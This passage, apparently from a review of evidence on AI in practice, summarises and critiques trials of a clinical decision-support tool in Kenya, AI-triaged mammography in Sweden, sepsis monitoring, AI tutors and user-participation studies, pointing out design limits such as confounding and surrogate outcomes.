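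Clinicians' behaviour changed. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red warning (the software recorded warnings for clinicians without access but didn't show them). The figure fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. However, a clinician can clear some warnings by writing fuller notes, and the doctors who rated the visits saw only the notes. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

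*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult benefited patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, who treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The result is therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

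Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was ambitious when 98% of patients were doing well without the tool. Records did improve with AI Consult, and the odds that an expert panel would rate a treatment plan more highly were 1.71 times as high. Better plans may help patients in ways that two weeks of follow-up can't detect, or the tool may mostly improve what clinicians write down.

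The trial compared the tool with no tool, so it did not test the design either. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use it, so the coaching that accompanied the larger error reductions may have been weaker. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already used AI Consult and learned from it, which would make the two groups more alike.

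Despite this attention to design, clinicians often misjudged when to rely on the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered only 284 of these decisions justified. Since most of the advice was sound, under-reliance was probably more common than over-reliance.

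Over-reliance also occurs in clinical care. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a language model in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, where the model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59% of those cases, though a follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

### Dividing the work differently

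AI Consult checks the work of a clinician who still does the whole job. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, researchers instead used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

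In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The share of cancers caught slightly overstates the benefit of AI here. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or before the next one, so it rises if screening finds more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble. The published figures imply that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group, while cancers diagnosed between screenings were only 12% less common, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers were surely worth finding early, but the trial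 cannot yet show how many.

The trial is still the best evidence that a deliberate division of work between people and AI can succeed on a large scale. Most mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, and detection did not suffer. But the comparison group had neither the software nor the new division of work, so the trial tested both together. To isolate the effect of the division, researchers would have to give the same software to a comparison group in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

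*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in five American emergency departments that combined automatic monitoring with nurses who guided each case and specialists who advised by video or phone. With the system, 78.3% of patients received every required step of care, up from 68.4% in an earlier period. The extra nurses and specialists might have achieved much of this improvement without AI.

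### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors published in 2026 suggest that similar tools can have very different effects depending on how people use them. The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much students' scores vary.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*) | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 |
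| 18 Tennessee middle schools (Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away*) | It came with Khan Academy's exercises, and students seldom used it | Small gains, much like those from the exercises without a tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*) | Some sections of a course had access to it | Final grades fell by 0.37 |

A gain of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move one down to about the 36th. These results may mean that a tutor works when a teacher leads its use. Given the Tennessee result, it is hard to argue that simply providing a tutor is enough.

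But the trials also differed in their tutors and in the students' ages, subjects and countries. No trial compared different teaching arrangements, so none shows how much the arrangement contributed. A proper test would randomly assign classes to use the same tutor with or without a teacher in charge. Stronger students gained most in Sierra Leone, which is a reason to report weaker students' results separately.

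### Whether involving users improves the result

Explanations, pauses and traffic lights are products of design, whereas human-centred design is a process that its advocates claim leads to better products. To test that claim directly, researchers would have to assign some development teams to work with users and others to work without them, then compare the systems they built. That would be expensive, and most of the evidence comes from comparing projects whose teams chose their own methods.

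The main synthesis, *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), predates modern AI. In it, Jun He and William King pooled about 80 studies of software projects and concluded that user participation was minimally to moderately beneficial, with generally stronger effects on users' attitudes and behaviour, such as their satisfaction, than on productivity.

The effect is in the direction advocates would expect, but it is modest for a practice they often describe as essential. It may not even be causal, because well-run projects probably find it easier to involve users. People who helped build a system may also rate it kindly. But "participation" can mean anything from one meeting to years of joint work, so the average could hide a larger benefit from doing it well.

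Recent writing on healthcare AI is often more confident than this. Liu (2026) states in *The Design-Driven Innovation Path of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that human-centred design "has proven to significantly improve product usability and user acceptance". The supporting examples include tools for transplant nurses and a project on relations between nurses and patients in rural Tanzania, where the evidence came from participants' feedback. These examples show that teams can use the method in many settings, but not that it significantly improves usability or acceptance.

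*Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* (Scanzera, Beversluis and colleagues, 2023) describes a careful design process for AI eye screening in Chicago but reports no outcomes. The team worked with a family medicine clinic where 56% of patients with diabetes were overdue for an eye check. They interviewed staff, observed their work and realised that the programme would depend on the clinic's medical assistants, who already had several other jobs. They then drew up six principles, including simple workflows and support from front-line staff, and repeatedly revised the plan with the people who would carry it out.

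The biggest change in the plan was that a medical assistant would book the eye specialist appointment before the patient went home. Of 323 patients the clinic had referred in a year, the team expected only about 130 to complete the visit, partly because patients had to arrange it themselves after leaving. The change is sensible, and it addresses the sort of obstacle that Google met in Thailand after its system was already in use. But when Scanzera and colleagues published the plan, they had no data on whether more patients kept their appointments.

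In an earlier American study, 55.4% of patients attended follow-up eye care after AI screening, compared with 18.7% before the clinic introduced it. Staff also referred patients immediately and phoned them several times to remind them, so much of the increase may not be due to the AI.
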